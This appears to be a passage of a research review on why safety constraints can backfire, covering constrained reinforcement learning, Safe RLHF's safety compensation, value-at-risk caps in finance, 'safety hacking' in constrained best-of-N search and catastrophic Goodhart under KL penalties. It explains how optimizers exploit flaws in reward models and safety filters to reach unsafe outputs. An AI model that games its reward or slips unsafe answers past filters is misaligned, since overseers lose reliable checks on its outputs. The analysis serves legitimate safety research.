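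Limiting the worst runs requires an estimate of how bad they will be. Yang's method, Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic (WCSAC), predicts the average and standard deviation of future harm for each state and action. It assumes harm follows a bell curve and penalizes the average plus k standard deviations, where k is about 0.2 when the goal is to limit harm in the worst 90% of runs and 1.75 for the worst 10%. A bell curve can underestimate a long tail, so Yang later developed a version that predicts quantiles instead.

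The method has another weakness. *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (2023) found that the amount of harm barely changed when the researchers set WCSAC to be more cautious. The paper attributes this to WCSAC estimating a tail for each situation and then averaging those tails, instead of measuring the tail over whole runs. Suppose a robot always does 100 units of harm from one starting point in ten and none from the others. Each starting point has only one outcome, so the average of the separate tails is 10, but the harm in the worst tenth of runs is 100.

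WCSAC had mixed results in Tetteh and Fleming's own tests. It kept the tail cost within budget on both the HalfCheetah and the Ant, but its return was good on the HalfCheetah and −683 on the Ant. On the Hopper, the worst tenth of episodes had a cost of 180.

*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* sets the penalty rate λ from the harm measured in completed runs, so a prediction that underestimates the tail can't keep λ too low. But Tetteh and Fleming point out that its main results give only average harm, which can't show whether the worst runs improved.

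In *BCPPO*, Hou, Chen and Rui (2026) take a less direct approach. They train five networks to predict future cost and penalize actions on which the networks disagree, since disagreement can mean the robot has little experience of the situation. They compared this method with six others on five tasks, with five training runs each. The costs were artificial, consisting of a small cost for forceful actions and an occasional spike.

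Of the 175 final policies, 18 met the average limit but exceeded it in their worst runs. Most combinations of method and task didn't show that pattern, so policies that met the average limit often had an acceptable tail too. But each policy had only 20 test runs, so the tail measure was just the single worst run, and the tests could easily have missed rarer disasters.

On all three navigation tasks, BCPPO's worst runs were less harmful than those of the three methods with ordinary average limits. In one task, which involves pushing an object, its worst runs did 0.20 units of harm per step, compared with 1.33 for PPO-Lagrangian and 6.20 for FOCOPS. On the Hopper, the harm in its worst runs was 0.013, compared with 0.099 for PPO-Lagrangian, but its reward was 773 instead of 3,498.

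λ also multiplies the disagreement penalty, so the penalty doesn't limit the tail independently. When average harm is low enough for λ to fall to zero, the robot optimizes only for reward, however severe its rare failures are. On the Ant, λ was above zero in only 0.1% of recorded updates, so the new penalty can hardly explain the result there. Hou and colleagues say that the method does not guarantee safety.

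*SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the adjustable penalty with a switch. After a batch of runs, the algorithm compares the distribution of harm with a reference distribution that the designers consider acceptable, and uses the difference to calculate an upper bound on the risk. If the bound is low enough, the robot optimizes for reward. Otherwise it only reduces harm, so no amount of reward can offset a violation.

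SteinGate had fewer and less severe violations during training than competing methods. But it counts every cost above the budget as equal to the budget, so with a budget of 25 it treats a cost of 26 the same as a cost of 400. Chemingui and colleagues chose this because they regard any violation as catastrophic. Where the size of a violation matters, the rule is effectively a cap on the probability of a loss and, like any such cap, ignores how large the loss is.

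### Safe answers that offset unsafe ones

Developers also use average limits to train language models. One method, Safe RLHF, scores each answer with two models trained on people's judgments, a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. It maximizes average helpfulness while keeping average cost at or below zero, usually with the Lagrangian method. An answer counts as safe if its own cost is zero or less.

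A robot's safest run has a harm score of zero, so it can't make up for much harm in other runs. A language model's answers can have negative scores, which removes the protection that an average limit gives with robots. A very safe answer has a large negative score and can offset a very harmful one. If 99 answers score −10 each, a single answer can score 990 and the average will still be zero.

In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this safety compensation. In their example, a model's answers to two prompts have harm scores of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the limit even though the second answer is unsafe. They also took a model that already met the average limit but gave unsafe answers to nearly half of the prompts. Training it further with the same limit didn't reduce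 the number of unsafe answers.

Their repair is to replace each cost C with max(C, 0) before averaging. The two answers then cost 0 and 5, the average is 2.5, and extra safety on the first prompt can't lower it. The average reaches zero only when every answer is safe. The penalty rate rises for as long as any answer is unsafe, up to a maximum, and never falls. They tested this on Llama 3.2 3B, a small model:

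| Training | Average cost | Safe answers according to cost model | Safe answers according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 7.51 | 42% | 22% |
| Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 77% | 46% |
| Rectified penalty | −12.43 | 91% | 69% |

Safe RLHF met its average limit easily, but the cost model still rated almost a quarter of the answers unsafe. The rectified penalty cut that share to 9%, and the model became slightly more helpful than it was before safety training. On an older model, Alpaca-7B, 91% of answers were safe with Safe RLHF and 96% with the rectified penalty.

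Safe RLHF nearly doubled the starting model's share of safe answers, so these results show no sign of backfire. They don't rule it out, because Peng and colleagues didn't train the model for helpfulness alone, and the share of unsafe answers doesn't measure how harmful the worst ones are. GPT-4 also rated far fewer answers safe than the cost model did, including after training with the rectified penalty. Some of the remaining harm may therefore lie in answers that the cost model wrongly rates as safe, and no change to the averaging can fix those ratings.

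Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the trained model's whole range of costs with a reference model's. Ideally, the trained model's cost would be no higher at any percentile, from its safest answers to its most harmful. To make training practical, they add up the improvements over all percentiles and require the total to reach a set amount. They can also weight the percentiles, for example by counting only the worst answers.

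The practical version is weaker than the ideal. With equal weights and a required improvement of 10, a model can qualify by improving 90% of its answers by 12 points each, even if the rest get much worse. The mathematical guarantee holds only if no percentile gets worse. Chittepu and colleagues say this is typically almost true by the end of training. Counting only the worst answers doesn't fix this, because large improvements at some of the worst percentiles can still offset worse results at others, and it leaves the rest of the answers uncontrolled.

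The small starting model gave safe answers 55% of the time. Training it with Safe RLHF raised that to 93%, and training it with the version that counted only the worst answers raised it to 97%. Compared with Safe RLHF, this version lowered the harm scores of the worst answers but raised the average harm score, and its answers were less helpful. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests not used in training, GPT-4o-mini rated this version's answer less harmful than Safe RLHF's for 29% of prompts, more harmful for 25% and equally harmful for the rest. That difference is smaller than the variation between training runs.

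## A cap on the probability of a loss

The simulated robots' worst runs were hard to interpret because training often failed to find the best policy. For a model investor, economists can calculate the best policy exactly, which shows what a constraint does when the optimizer makes no mistakes. The clearest proof of backfire comes from one of these calculations. Basak and Shapiro studied a cap on value at risk, which was becoming the industry standard in the late 1990s. Their investor must keep the chance of ending with less than a set amount, the floor, at or below a probability α:

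P(final wealth ≥ floor) ≥ 1 − α.

At α = 1 the cap has no effect. At α = 0 the investor must always end at or above the floor, a strategy known as portfolio insurance.

### Three states and a budget of 100

The investor maximizes expected utility, where utility is a score that rises with wealth, but by less with each extra dollar. A loss therefore lowers the score more than an equal gain raises it, so the investor has some reason to avoid large losses even without a cap.

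The model lets the investor choose a level of wealth for each state the economy could end in, as long as the whole plan fits the budget. A contract that pays $1 only in a crash costs more than one that pays $1 only in an equally likely boom, because most people are short of money in a crash and will pay in advance to have some then. The investor's choice depends on each state's price per unit of probability, ξ. If the crash contract costs 8.25 cents and a crash has a probability of 5%, then ξ = 0.0825/0.05 = 1.65.

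Suppose that an investor has 100 to invest, there is no interest, and utility is the logarithm of final wealth. The floor is 95 and α is 5%. There are three states:

| | Good | Middling | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Price per unit of probability | 0.80 | 1.15 | 1.65 |
| Cost of one unit of wealth | 0.40 | 0.5175 | 0.0825 |

The last row is the product of the first two, so the budget is

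0.40 × W_good + 0.5175 × W_middling + 0.0825 × W_bad = 100.

With no cap, an investor with logarithmic utility spends on each state in proportion to its probability, here 50, 45 and 5. Dividing each amount by the cost of one unit of wealth in that state gives final wealth of 125, 87.0 and 60.6. The investor ends below the floor half the time.

The middling state has a probability of 45%, so the investor must raise wealth there to 95 to meet the cap. That costs 0.5175 × 95 = 49.16, or 4.16 more than before. The investor splits the remaining 50.84 between the other two states, still in the ratio of ten to one, spending 46.22 on the good state, which buys 115.5, and 4.62 on the bad state, which buys 56.0.

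| Constraint | Good | Middling | Bad | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 125.0 | 87.0 | 60.6 | 50.0 + 45.0 + 5.0 |
| At most a 5% chance of ending below 95 | 115.5 | 95.0 | 56.0 | 46.2 + 49.2 + 4.6 |
| Price-weighted shortfall of at most 2 | 112.5 | 95.0 | 70.8 | 45.0 + 49.2 + 5.8 |
| Never below 95 | 107.5 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 43.0 + 49.2 + 7.8 |

The cap cuts the chance of ending below the floor from 50% to 5%, and the average shortfall below the floor drops from 5.3 to 1.9. But the worst outcome falls from 60.6 to 56.0, because the investor gives up wealth in the bad state to help pay for insurance in the middling one. A stricter floor of 100 lowers the worst outcome further, to 53.2.

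### Why the worst states stay uninsured

Basak and Shapiro proved the same result for any number of states and any ordinary risk-averse utility function. In their first proposition, the best final wealth under a binding cap depends only on the state's price ξ:

- I(yξ) in the good states, where ξ is low;
- the floor in the intermediate states;
- I(yξ) again in the bad states, where ξ is highest.

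Here y measures how tight the budget is, and I converts a price into the wealth the investor would choose at that price. For logarithmic utility, I(yξ) is 1/(yξ). An investor without a cap uses the same formula in every state, but with a lower y. Insuring the intermediate states uses money and raises y, so wealth falls in every uninsured state, including all the worst ones.

The cap permits losses with probability α. To save the most money, the investor goes uninsured in the states where insurance is most expensive, up to a total probability of exactly α. Neither the investor's wealth nor attitude to risk affects which states these are. In the example, the capped investor ends with either 56 or at least 95, never with an amount in between.

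The proof replaces the cap with a fixed bonus for each state in which wealth reaches the floor. In the example, any bonus between about 0.015 and 0.168 units of utility leads the investor to insure the middling state and abandon the bad one. The investor forgoes the same bonus whether wealth misses the floor by 1 or by 40, so the cap provides no reason to limit the loss in an abandoned state. The fixed penalty on harmful runs in the opening section had the same flaw.

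The second proposition concerns large losses, meaning those beyond the edge of the uninsured region. Their expected size is at least as great with the cap as without it, whether or not the calculation weights losses by state prices. The proposition assumes that the investor's appetite for risk is a constant proportion of wealth, and that interest rates and the market's reward for risk don't change.

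The increase is modest in the settings that Basak and Shapiro considered realistic. When they varied the horizon from three months to a year and α from 1% to 5%, the cap raised losses in the uninsured states by 1% to 10%. In the three-state example, the shortfall below the floor rises by 13%, from 34.4 to 39.0. Basak and Shapiro also mention losses two to ten times larger, but that figure compares the cap with a better constraint, not with no constraint.

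The cap also changes how the investor trades as the market falls. The investor first sells stock to protect the floor. If the market keeps falling, the investor buys stock again in the hope of getting back to the floor, and may hold a larger share of the portfolio in stock than an uncapped investor would. The investor returns to the uncapped investor's share only when recovery is very unlikely. In a model market containing both kinds of investor, this buying makes prices more volatile in downturns, so the cap also affects investors who never adopted it.

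### Limiting the size of the loss

Basak and Shapiro propose limiting the expected shortfall below the floor, with each state weighted by its price as well as its probability:

E[ξ × max(floor − final wealth, 0)] ≤ ε.

In the example, this quantity is 7.0 with no constraint and 3.2 with the probability cap. Suppose the limit ε is 2. The investor again raises wealth in the middling state to 95, so the whole permitted shortfall is in the bad state. Setting 0.0825 × (95 − W_bad) equal to 2 gives final wealth of 70.8 in the bad state, which costs 5.84. Wealth of 95 in the middling state costs 49.16, and the remaining 45 buys wealth of 112.5 in the good state.

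The shortfall limit makes the worst outcome better than it was without any constraint, and the investor gives up little. By the investor's own utility, the uncapped plan is worth as much as a guaranteed 102.4, the plan with the probability cap 102.0, and the plan with the shortfall limit 101.9. Replacing the cap with the limit therefore raises the worst outcome by almost 15 and lowers the plan's value to the investor by less than 0.2.

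This repair also works in general. Basak and Shapiro prove that an investor under the shortfall limit ends with at least as much in every bad state as an uncapped investor, and never holds a larger share of stock.

That guarantee requires the price weights, although a footnote in the paper suggests that leaving them out makes little difference. The formula it gives for the worst states is I(z₁ξ − z₂), where z₂ comes from the limit and z₁ is higher than the uncapped investor's y. In a sufficiently expensive state, z₁ξ − z₂ exceeds yξ, so the investor ends with less than an uncapped investor would.

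Ordinary expected shortfall (CVaR) also weights states only by probability, so limiting it can backfire too. With the same three probabilities but prices of 0.64, 1.20 and 2.80, one unit of wealth costs 0.32, 0.54 and 0.14 in the three states, and the unconstrained investor ends with 156.3, 83.3 and 35.7. Average wealth over the worst half of outcomes is 0.9 × 83.3 + 0.1 × 35.7 = 78.6. If a regulator requires this average to be at least 90, the best plan becomes 135.1, 96.2 and 34.6, so the worst outcome gets slightly worse.

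This happens because raising the average costs less in the middling state than in the bad state. One more unit in the middling state costs 0.54 and raises the average by 0.9, which is a cost of 0.60 per point of average. One more unit in the bad state costs only 0.14, but it raises the average by just 0.1, so each point costs 1.40.

Weighting the average by price solves the problem, because the requirement then sets a minimum on how much the investor spends on the worst half. The unconstrained investor spends 50 on that half. If the regulator requires 56, the investor raises wealth in both states in that half by 12%, to 93.3 and 40.0, and ends with 137.5 in the good state.

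A limit is less likely to backfire when it covers a smaller part of the tail. In an example like this one, slightly tightening a limit on the worst 5% lowers wealth only in states that cost more than 20 times the typical price within that 5%. Standard market models contain such states because state prices have no upper bound, but the states can be extremely rare.

### Traders who are indifferent to extreme losses

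So far the investor has disliked losses more the larger they were. A trader at a bank may care little whether they lose ten million dollars of the bank's money or a billion, because they would lose their job either way. *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management* (Armstrong and Brigo, 2017) describes such people with a utility function that flattens out as losses grow. For example, if utility falls with the square root of the loss, a loss 100 times larger feels only ten times worse.

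They prove that a limit on either VaR or expected shortfall at the end of the trading period doesn't lower the highest expected utility this trader can approach. The proof uses a bet that usually pays a fixed gain but very rarely causes an enormous loss.

Suppose the rule is that the average result in the worst 5% of cases must be no lower than −10, and the trader wants to gain 100 almost every time. Both of the following bets just meet the rule:

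| Chance of the loss | Size of the loss | Trader's expected utility | Expected squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5,400 | 9.92 | 29,160 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 549,900 | 9.99 | 3.0 million |

The second loss is about 100 times as large but 100 times as rare, so the two losses contribute about the same amount to the average. The trader prefers the second bet. VaR at 95% is even less useful here, because both bets show a gain at that level.

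The trader also has to pay for the usual gain of 100, and raises the money by selling promises to pay out in the rare state. A trader with no capital can cover the cost only if buyers pay about 18 or more per unit of probability. The theorem assumes that this price rises without limit as states become rarer, as it does in the Black–Scholes model, the standard textbook model of option prices.

Armstrong and Brigo (2020), in *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures*, show that if traders can buy and sell a payoff for every state, a limit on expected shortfall in the worst fraction p fails completely only when some states cost at least 1/p per unit of probability, ignoring interest. For the worst 5%, this threshold is 20. In the Black–Scholes model, with the reward for risk that Basak and Shapiro used and a horizon of one year, states that expensive have a combined probability below one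 in 100 trillion. A trader's losses in those states would have to be correspondingly huge, and no buyer would believe the trader's promise to cover them. In that model, the theorem is correct but has little bearing on what a real trader could do.

Limits on VaR and expected shortfall may fail in real option markets. In their 2020 paper, Armstrong and Brigo searched for portfolios that cost nothing, have no measured risk and have some chance of a profit. A trader who finds one can double it repeatedly without breaching the limit, because VaR and expected shortfall grow in proportion to the position and so stay at zero. The search covered options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, using the buying and selling prices on five days in February 2014. Under both of the probability models they tried, such portfolios existed even when the limit covered only the worst 0.4% of outcomes,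 so a limit on the worst 1% would have failed as well.

The finding depends heavily on the probability model, and repeated simulations of the same day gave noticeably different thresholds. The calculation also assumes that traders can buy any quantity at the quoted price. If all returns follow a bell curve, the problem almost disappears. A limit on the worst 1% would then fail only if investments offered a Sharpe ratio (expected return above the interest rate, divided by volatility) of about 2.7, which is unrealistic over a year or less.

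A limit on expected utility works much better. The risk manager chooses a second utility function in which the penalty grows faster than the loss, such as minus the square of the loss, and sets a minimum on its expected value. In the table, the expected squared loss rises a hundredfold from the first bet to the second, so the limit excludes the bets the trader likes best. Armstrong and Brigo prove for the Black–Scholes market that a trader subject to such a limit can't reach unlimited utility. The 2020 paper extends this to any market with finitely many assets and no risk-free profits, and even a slight extra weight on large losses is enough.

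### Limits that apply throughout trading

The limits above apply only to the final result, but banks usually check their traders' risks at least daily. Basak and Shapiro report that their investor's plan keeps the same structure when the cap applies repeatedly, though their article omits the details. Cuoco, He and Isaenko (2008) instead found that a continuously updated VaR limit can reduce the investor's exposure to risk in every state, according to *The Importance of Dynamic Risk Constraints for Limited Liability Operators* (Armstrong, Brigo and Tse, 2020).

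Armstrong and colleagues apply continuous limits to the trader who is indifferent to extreme losses. At every moment, a risk manager estimates the possible loss over a short window, assuming the trader's holdings stay the same. With a single stock, the estimated loss is proportional to the position, so the risk limit caps how much stock the trader can hold. The trader can no longer build the bet with the rare, enormous loss, because reproducing it by trading stock sometimes requires a huge position shortly before the end.

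The limit restrains the trader if and only if the stock's Sharpe ratio is below a threshold. The threshold depends on the length of the window and the part of the tail that the manager measures, but not on the size of the permitted loss. For expected shortfall in the worst 1% over 30 trading days, with no interest, the threshold is an annualized Sharpe ratio of about 7.7, far above the Sharpe ratios of ordinary investments. With a one-year window, it would be about 2.7.

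To count as restraining the trader, a limit needs only to lower the best attainable utility at some levels of wealth, so it can pass this test and still be too loose. In one of the paper's examples, a limit that permits the trader to lose all the starting capital allows a stock position 4.7 times that capital. Armstrong and colleagues also calculated that trading under a tight limit left a risk-averse manager slightly better off than leaving the money idle, but the manager was worse off once the permitted loss exceeded about 130% of the starting capital.

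The protection disappears again if the trader can buy and sell options, because the trader can then buy the dangerous bet directly, in a form that comfortably meets the limit. Whenever market moves bring the measured risk close to the limit, the trader can replace the bet with a new one that meets it, and can repeat this until the end, so the manager never detects a breach. A continuous limit on expected utility would still work, because the bets that satisfy the trader would violate it.

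### Market jumps and life insurance

Two other studies are more favorable to caps on VaR. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management Using Options*, add sudden market jumps to Basak and Shapiro's model. They find that the capped investor moves closer to full portfolio insurance and, halfway through the year, is ahead of the uncapped investor in more of the bad states. They conclude that jumps lessen the problem.

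By their own figures, most of the cap's extra loss appears to remain at the end of the year. Suppose two investors with logarithmic utility each start with 100, and one faces a 1% cap. If investors demand no extra reward for the risk of jumps, then at the edge of the uninsured region the capped investor ends with 40.0 and the uncapped one with 44.8. If market prices treat jumps as twice as frequent as they are, the figures are 12.5 and 16.7. The cap's extra loss shrinks only from 4.8 to 4.2, and as a share of the uncapped investor's remaining money it grows from 11% to 25%.

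Jumps also make the cap harder to meet. An investor who ignores them will misjudge which states make up the worst 1%, leave too many uninsured and exceed the permitted probability of loss. Zhang and colleagues suggest this happened at many financial institutions during the financial crisis.

*Non-concave optimal investment with Value-at-Risk constraint* (2018) gives a stronger counterexample. It models a life insurer that guarantees policyholders a payment and invests in its shareholders' interests. If the insurer's assets fall short of the guarantee, the policyholders receive whatever is left and the shareholders receive nothing. Shareholders gain nothing from assets in those states, so without regulation the insurer's best plan leaves it with no assets in the worst states.

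Without a cap on the probability of missing the guarantee, the insurer's worst states already end at zero, so adding the cap can't make them worse. The cap forces the insurer to cover more states and take less from the good ones, which makes the policyholders better off. The worst states that remain uncovered still end at zero, so the cap shrinks the tail but doesn't limit the losses in it. Basak and Shapiro's result differs because their unconstrained investor still had 60.6 in the bad state of the example and could lose some of it.

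A guaranteed minimum protects policyholders in every scenario, but it considerably reduces wealth in good times. In some of the paper's numerical cases, policyholders were better off with the probability cap than with a low guaranteed minimum.

### From investors to artificial agents

An agent that meets a limit on the share of harmful runs while giving up as little reward as possible will prevent the violations that are worth the least reward to it. The remaining violations are the most harmful ones only if preventing the worst harms also means giving up the most reward. This is plausible for a delivery robot that can easily avoid scraping walls but would have to drive slowly everywhere to be sure of never hitting a child. If a sensor could prevent the worst accidents with little loss of reward, the robot would use it first.

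For the cap to backfire in Basak and Shapiro's model, the states must also share a budget. If the investor could raise wealth in the middling state to 95 without taking any from the other states, wealth in the bad state would stay at 60.6. The cap would still not limit losses in the bad state, but it would not make them worse. An agent has a similar budget when precautions in different situations compete for battery charge, time or the capacity of a small neural network. When it can improve its behavior in one situation without giving up anything in another, this mechanism gives no reason to expect a safety constraint to backfire.

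The assumption that the investor can choose a result for each state separately applies less well to an agent that learns a policy, because one change to the policy often affects many situations. Learning to brake earlier for cyclists might also prevent a rare collision with a child, even if the designers' limit does not distinguish between hitting a cyclist and hitting a child.

Most agents also lack the investor's aversion to large losses. If the reward leaves out a kind of harm, the agent is as indifferent to the size of that harm as the trader who can lose only a job. But the trader's strategy works only if losses have no practical limit and buyers will pay for promises to cover them. A simulated robot that incurs a cost of at most 1 per step can't exceed 1,000 in 1,000 steps, and nobody pays it to accept a rare disaster. An agent that trades or signs contracts for a company has no such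 limit on its losses, and others will pay it to take on that kind of risk.

Designers can easily adapt the limit on expected utility by squaring the harm in each run before averaging. In the opening section's example, the average squared harm is 9 for plan A, which causes steady small harm, and 400 for plan B, which causes rare disasters, so a limit of 50 would allow A and reject B. Designers would still need enough test runs to find B's disasters.

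## A learned safety filter followed by a search for the best answer

A company can add a safety constraint to a language model without retraining it. The model generates N answers to each prompt, and a second model, the safety filter, rates how safe each answer is. A program discards every answer rated below a threshold. A reward model then scores the rest for quality, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. If the filter rejects all N answers, the user gets none. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) calls this procedure constrained best-of-N.

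The filter judges every answer separately, so a very safe answer can't offset an unsafe one as it can under an average limit. But the filter is only a proxy for safety and sometimes accepts an unsafe answer. Wachi and colleagues examine how these mistakes affect the search's results, and they call it safety hacking whenever the program returns an unsafe answer that passed the filter.

### How the search finds the filter's mistakes

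Suppose that 1% of a model's answers are unsafe, pass the filter and score higher than every safe answer. A program that samples one answer returns one of these 1% of the time. A program that samples N answers returns one whenever the sample contains at least one. If ε is the share of such answers, the probability of this is

1 − (1 − ε)^N.

With ε = 1%, it is about 63% at N = 100 and 99% at N = 500.

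Unsafe answers needn't outscore every safe answer for this to happen. For any score t, let Ψ_A(t) be the probability that a single sampled answer is safe, passes the filter and scores above t. Let Ψ_B(t) be the same probability for unsafe answers. The program is certain to return an unsafe answer if no accepted safe answer scores above t and at least one accepted unsafe answer does. The probability of an unsafe result is therefore at least

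(1 − Ψ_A(t))^N − (1 − Ψ_A(t) − Ψ_B(t))^N.

Suppose one answer in 100,000 is safe and scores above t, and one in 1,000 is unsafe, passes the filter and scores above t. A sample of 5,000 answers contains on average 0.05 of the safe ones and five of the unsafe ones, so the formula gives a probability of at least 94% that the search picks an unsafe answer.

Wachi and colleagues prove that the probability approaches 100% if, as N grows, there is always some score t_N for which

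N·Ψ_A(t_N) → 0 and N·Ψ_B(t_N) → ∞.

The expected number of safe answers above the score shrinks to zero, while the expected number of unsafe ones grows without limit. This happens when the scores of accepted unsafe answers have a heavier upper tail than those of safe answers. It can happen even if unsafe answers are rarer and score lower on average, because the result of a large search depends only on the highest scores.

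A filter's average accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of the result of a long search. In one of the paper's constructions, the average errors of both the filter and the reward model shrink towards zero along with ε, yet a large enough N still makes an unsafe result almost certain. A better filter does allow a longer search before unsafe results become likely. If ε is one in 10,000, a search through 256 answers returns an unsafe one 2.5% of the time, and a search through about 46,000 does so 99% of the time.

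### A simulation and a test with real models

Wachi and colleagues first simulated a set of answers in which 39% were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe and passed, and 60% were unsafe and failed. The safe answers had a true quality of 0.8, and the unsafe ones that passed had a true quality of 0.2. The reward model scored each answer at its true quality plus a random error, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for the safe answers and 1.0 for the unsafe ones that passed.

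The share of returned answers that were unsafe rose from 2.3% at N = 1 to 99.96% at N = 8,192, and average true quality fell from 0.79 to 0.20. A sample of 8,192 contains about 3,200 safe answers and 82 unsafe ones that the filter accepted. The highest-scoring safe answer scores about 1.5, but the highest-scoring unsafe one scores about 2.6 because the errors in unsafe answers' scores are five times as large.

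A larger search alone did not cause this. When both groups had an error of 0.2, the share of unsafe results fell to zero by N = 32, so searching longer made the program safer. When the error for the unsafe answers was 0.6, the share was 70% at N = 8,192.

They then tested real models on 893 harmful requests from three public collections, setting aside 179 of them for calibration. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, wrote 256 answers to each. Llama Guard 3 served as the filter, and a reward model called Beaver chose among the accepted answers. A separate classifier from HarmBench decided which answers were really unsafe. The researchers later replaced Beaver with another reward model, Skywork, and kept everything else the same. The table gives percentages of the cases in which the program returned an answer:

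| | N = 1 | N = 256, Beaver | N = 256, Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answer returned | 9.1% | 13.4% | 6.8% |
| No safe answer had passed the filter | 9.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| An unsafe answer outscored every accepted safe one | 0% | 11.7% | 5.3% |

A larger sample almost always contained an acceptable safe answer, which on its own would have made the program much safer. But with Beaver, the program chose unsafe answers over safe ones so often that the larger search was less safe than a single sample. With Skywork, this happened less than half as often, and the larger search was safer.

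The difference may come from what each reward model learned to score highly. Beaver is the helpfulness model from the Safe RLHF project. When a request is harmful, the most helpful answer is often the most dangerous one. Wachi and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they found that Beaver's highest scores went disproportionately to unsafe answers and Skywork's to safe ones.

With Google's ShieldGemma as the filter and Beaver as the reward model, the share of unsafe answers rose from 12.1% at N = 1 to 14.8% at N = 256. These figures exclude requests that got no answer, whose share fell from 14.2% to 1.3%. Counting every request, the share that received an unsafe answer rose from roughly 10.4% to 14.6%. Sampling until an answer passes gives the filter more chances to let an unsafe one through.

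The effect in these tests is far smaller than in the simulation, and it depends on the reward model. The tests also count unsafe answers but don't measure how harmful they are, so they can't show whether the worst answers got worse. The proofs assume that the program draws its samples independently. An agent that revises its answers in response to the scores might find the filter's mistakes faster, but Wachi and colleagues leave that question open.

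Robots can have the same problem. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. A program sampled N possible actions, kept those that a verifier predicted to be safe, and chose the one with the highest task score. As N grew, the program more often chose unsafe actions that the verifier had missed. A program that instead subtracts a safety penalty from the task score can choose an unsafe action even with a perfect verifier, because a high task score can outweigh the penalty.

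### Would the program be safer without the filter?

Wachi and colleagues compared the search with a random choice among the answers the filter accepted. The study shows that, when the filter is imperfect, searching for the best accepted answer can be less safe than choosing one at random. It doesn't show that filtering is worse than having no filter, because both versions used the filter.

To test whether the filter backfires, the researchers would have to run the same search on the same answers without it. If the answer chosen without the filter also passes the filter, the filter changes nothing. If that answer is unsafe and fails, the filter replaces it with another, which may be safe. The filter can turn a safe result into an unsafe one only by rejecting a safe answer that the search would otherwise have chosen.

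Suppose a user asks how to store bleach, and the model writes three answers. The first correctly warns which products form a toxic gas when mixed with bleach, and it has a reward score of 9. The second recommends a dangerous container and scores 8. The third is safe but vague and scores 5. If the filter rejects the first answer because it mentions toxic gas but accepts the second, the user gets the dangerous advice, which now has the highest score. Without the filter, the user would have got the correct warning.

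In the simulation, the filter never rejected a safe answer, so it never made an unsafe answer more likely, but its benefit disappeared as the search grew. Without the filter, 61% of single samples would have been unsafe, compared with about 2.5% of those that passed it. At N = 8,192, the same high-scoring unsafe answers would have won almost every time with or without the filter.

A filter could make the worst answers more harmful without increasing the number of unsafe ones, so counting unsafe answers would not detect the change. Suppose the filter reliably catches insults but misses wrong medicine doses. If an insulting answer would have won, the search instead picks the highest-scoring answer that passes the filter, which may give a wrong dose. This is the nearest unblocked strategy again, with a learned filter in place of a written ban. Measuring how often it happens would require grading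 answers by severity, with and without the filter.

### Staying close to a trusted model

Developers also try to stop a model from exploiting mistakes in its reward by limiting how far it can move from a trusted model, usually the one it started from. The reward model is most accurate on answers like those it was trained on, so staying near the starting model should keep the reward model's errors small.

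The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the trusted model gives answer x a probability of Q(x) and the new model gives it P(x), the divergence is

KL = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

measured in nats. In training, the optimizer typically maximizes the average reward minus β × KL, where β is the penalty rate. An alternative measure is the χ² (chi-squared) divergence,

χ² = Σ Q(x)·(P(x)/Q(x) − 1)².

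Suppose training raises the probability of one harmful answer from one in a million to one in a thousand and scales down the probabilities of all other answers slightly. If people asked the model a million questions a day, the harmful answer would appear about a thousand times a day instead of once. The harmful answer adds 0.001 × ln 1,000 = 0.0069 to the KL divergence, and the small reductions elsewhere subtract 0.0010, for a total of only about 0.006 nats. The χ² divergence is much larger, at about 0.000001 × 999², or almost 1. (Some papers halve this measure, which would make it 0.5.)

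KL is so small here because it takes the logarithm of each ratio and weights it by the new probability, which is still small. χ² squares the ratio instead. A model can therefore make rare answers much more common with little increase in KL. This matters most if a few rare answers have enormous reward scores.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) works out when a KL penalty fails for this reason. It splits the reward score U into an answer's true value V and an error X, so that U = V + X. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

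They prove that if the trusted model's reward scores are heavy-tailed, some policies have arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence. To build one, they choose a high score t and raise the probability of scoring above it to c/t, for a fixed c. This raises the average score by about c or more. As t increases, the policy produces these extreme answers less often, and the KL divergence shrinks to zero.

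The table shows this for c = 10. The trusted model exceeds a score of t with probability 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case and e^(−t) in the light-tailed case.

| Score t | New probability of exceeding t | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail | χ², heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 | 100 million |

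The average score rises by at least 10 in every row. With a light tail, the KL divergence is about 10 nats however rare the extreme answers are. With a heavy tail, it falls almost to zero as t increases, but χ² grows because the policy multiplies the probability of those answers by an ever larger factor.

If the heavy tail comes from the error rather than the true value, the extra reward is worthless. As the KL divergence approaches zero, the average true value ends up no higher than the trusted model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

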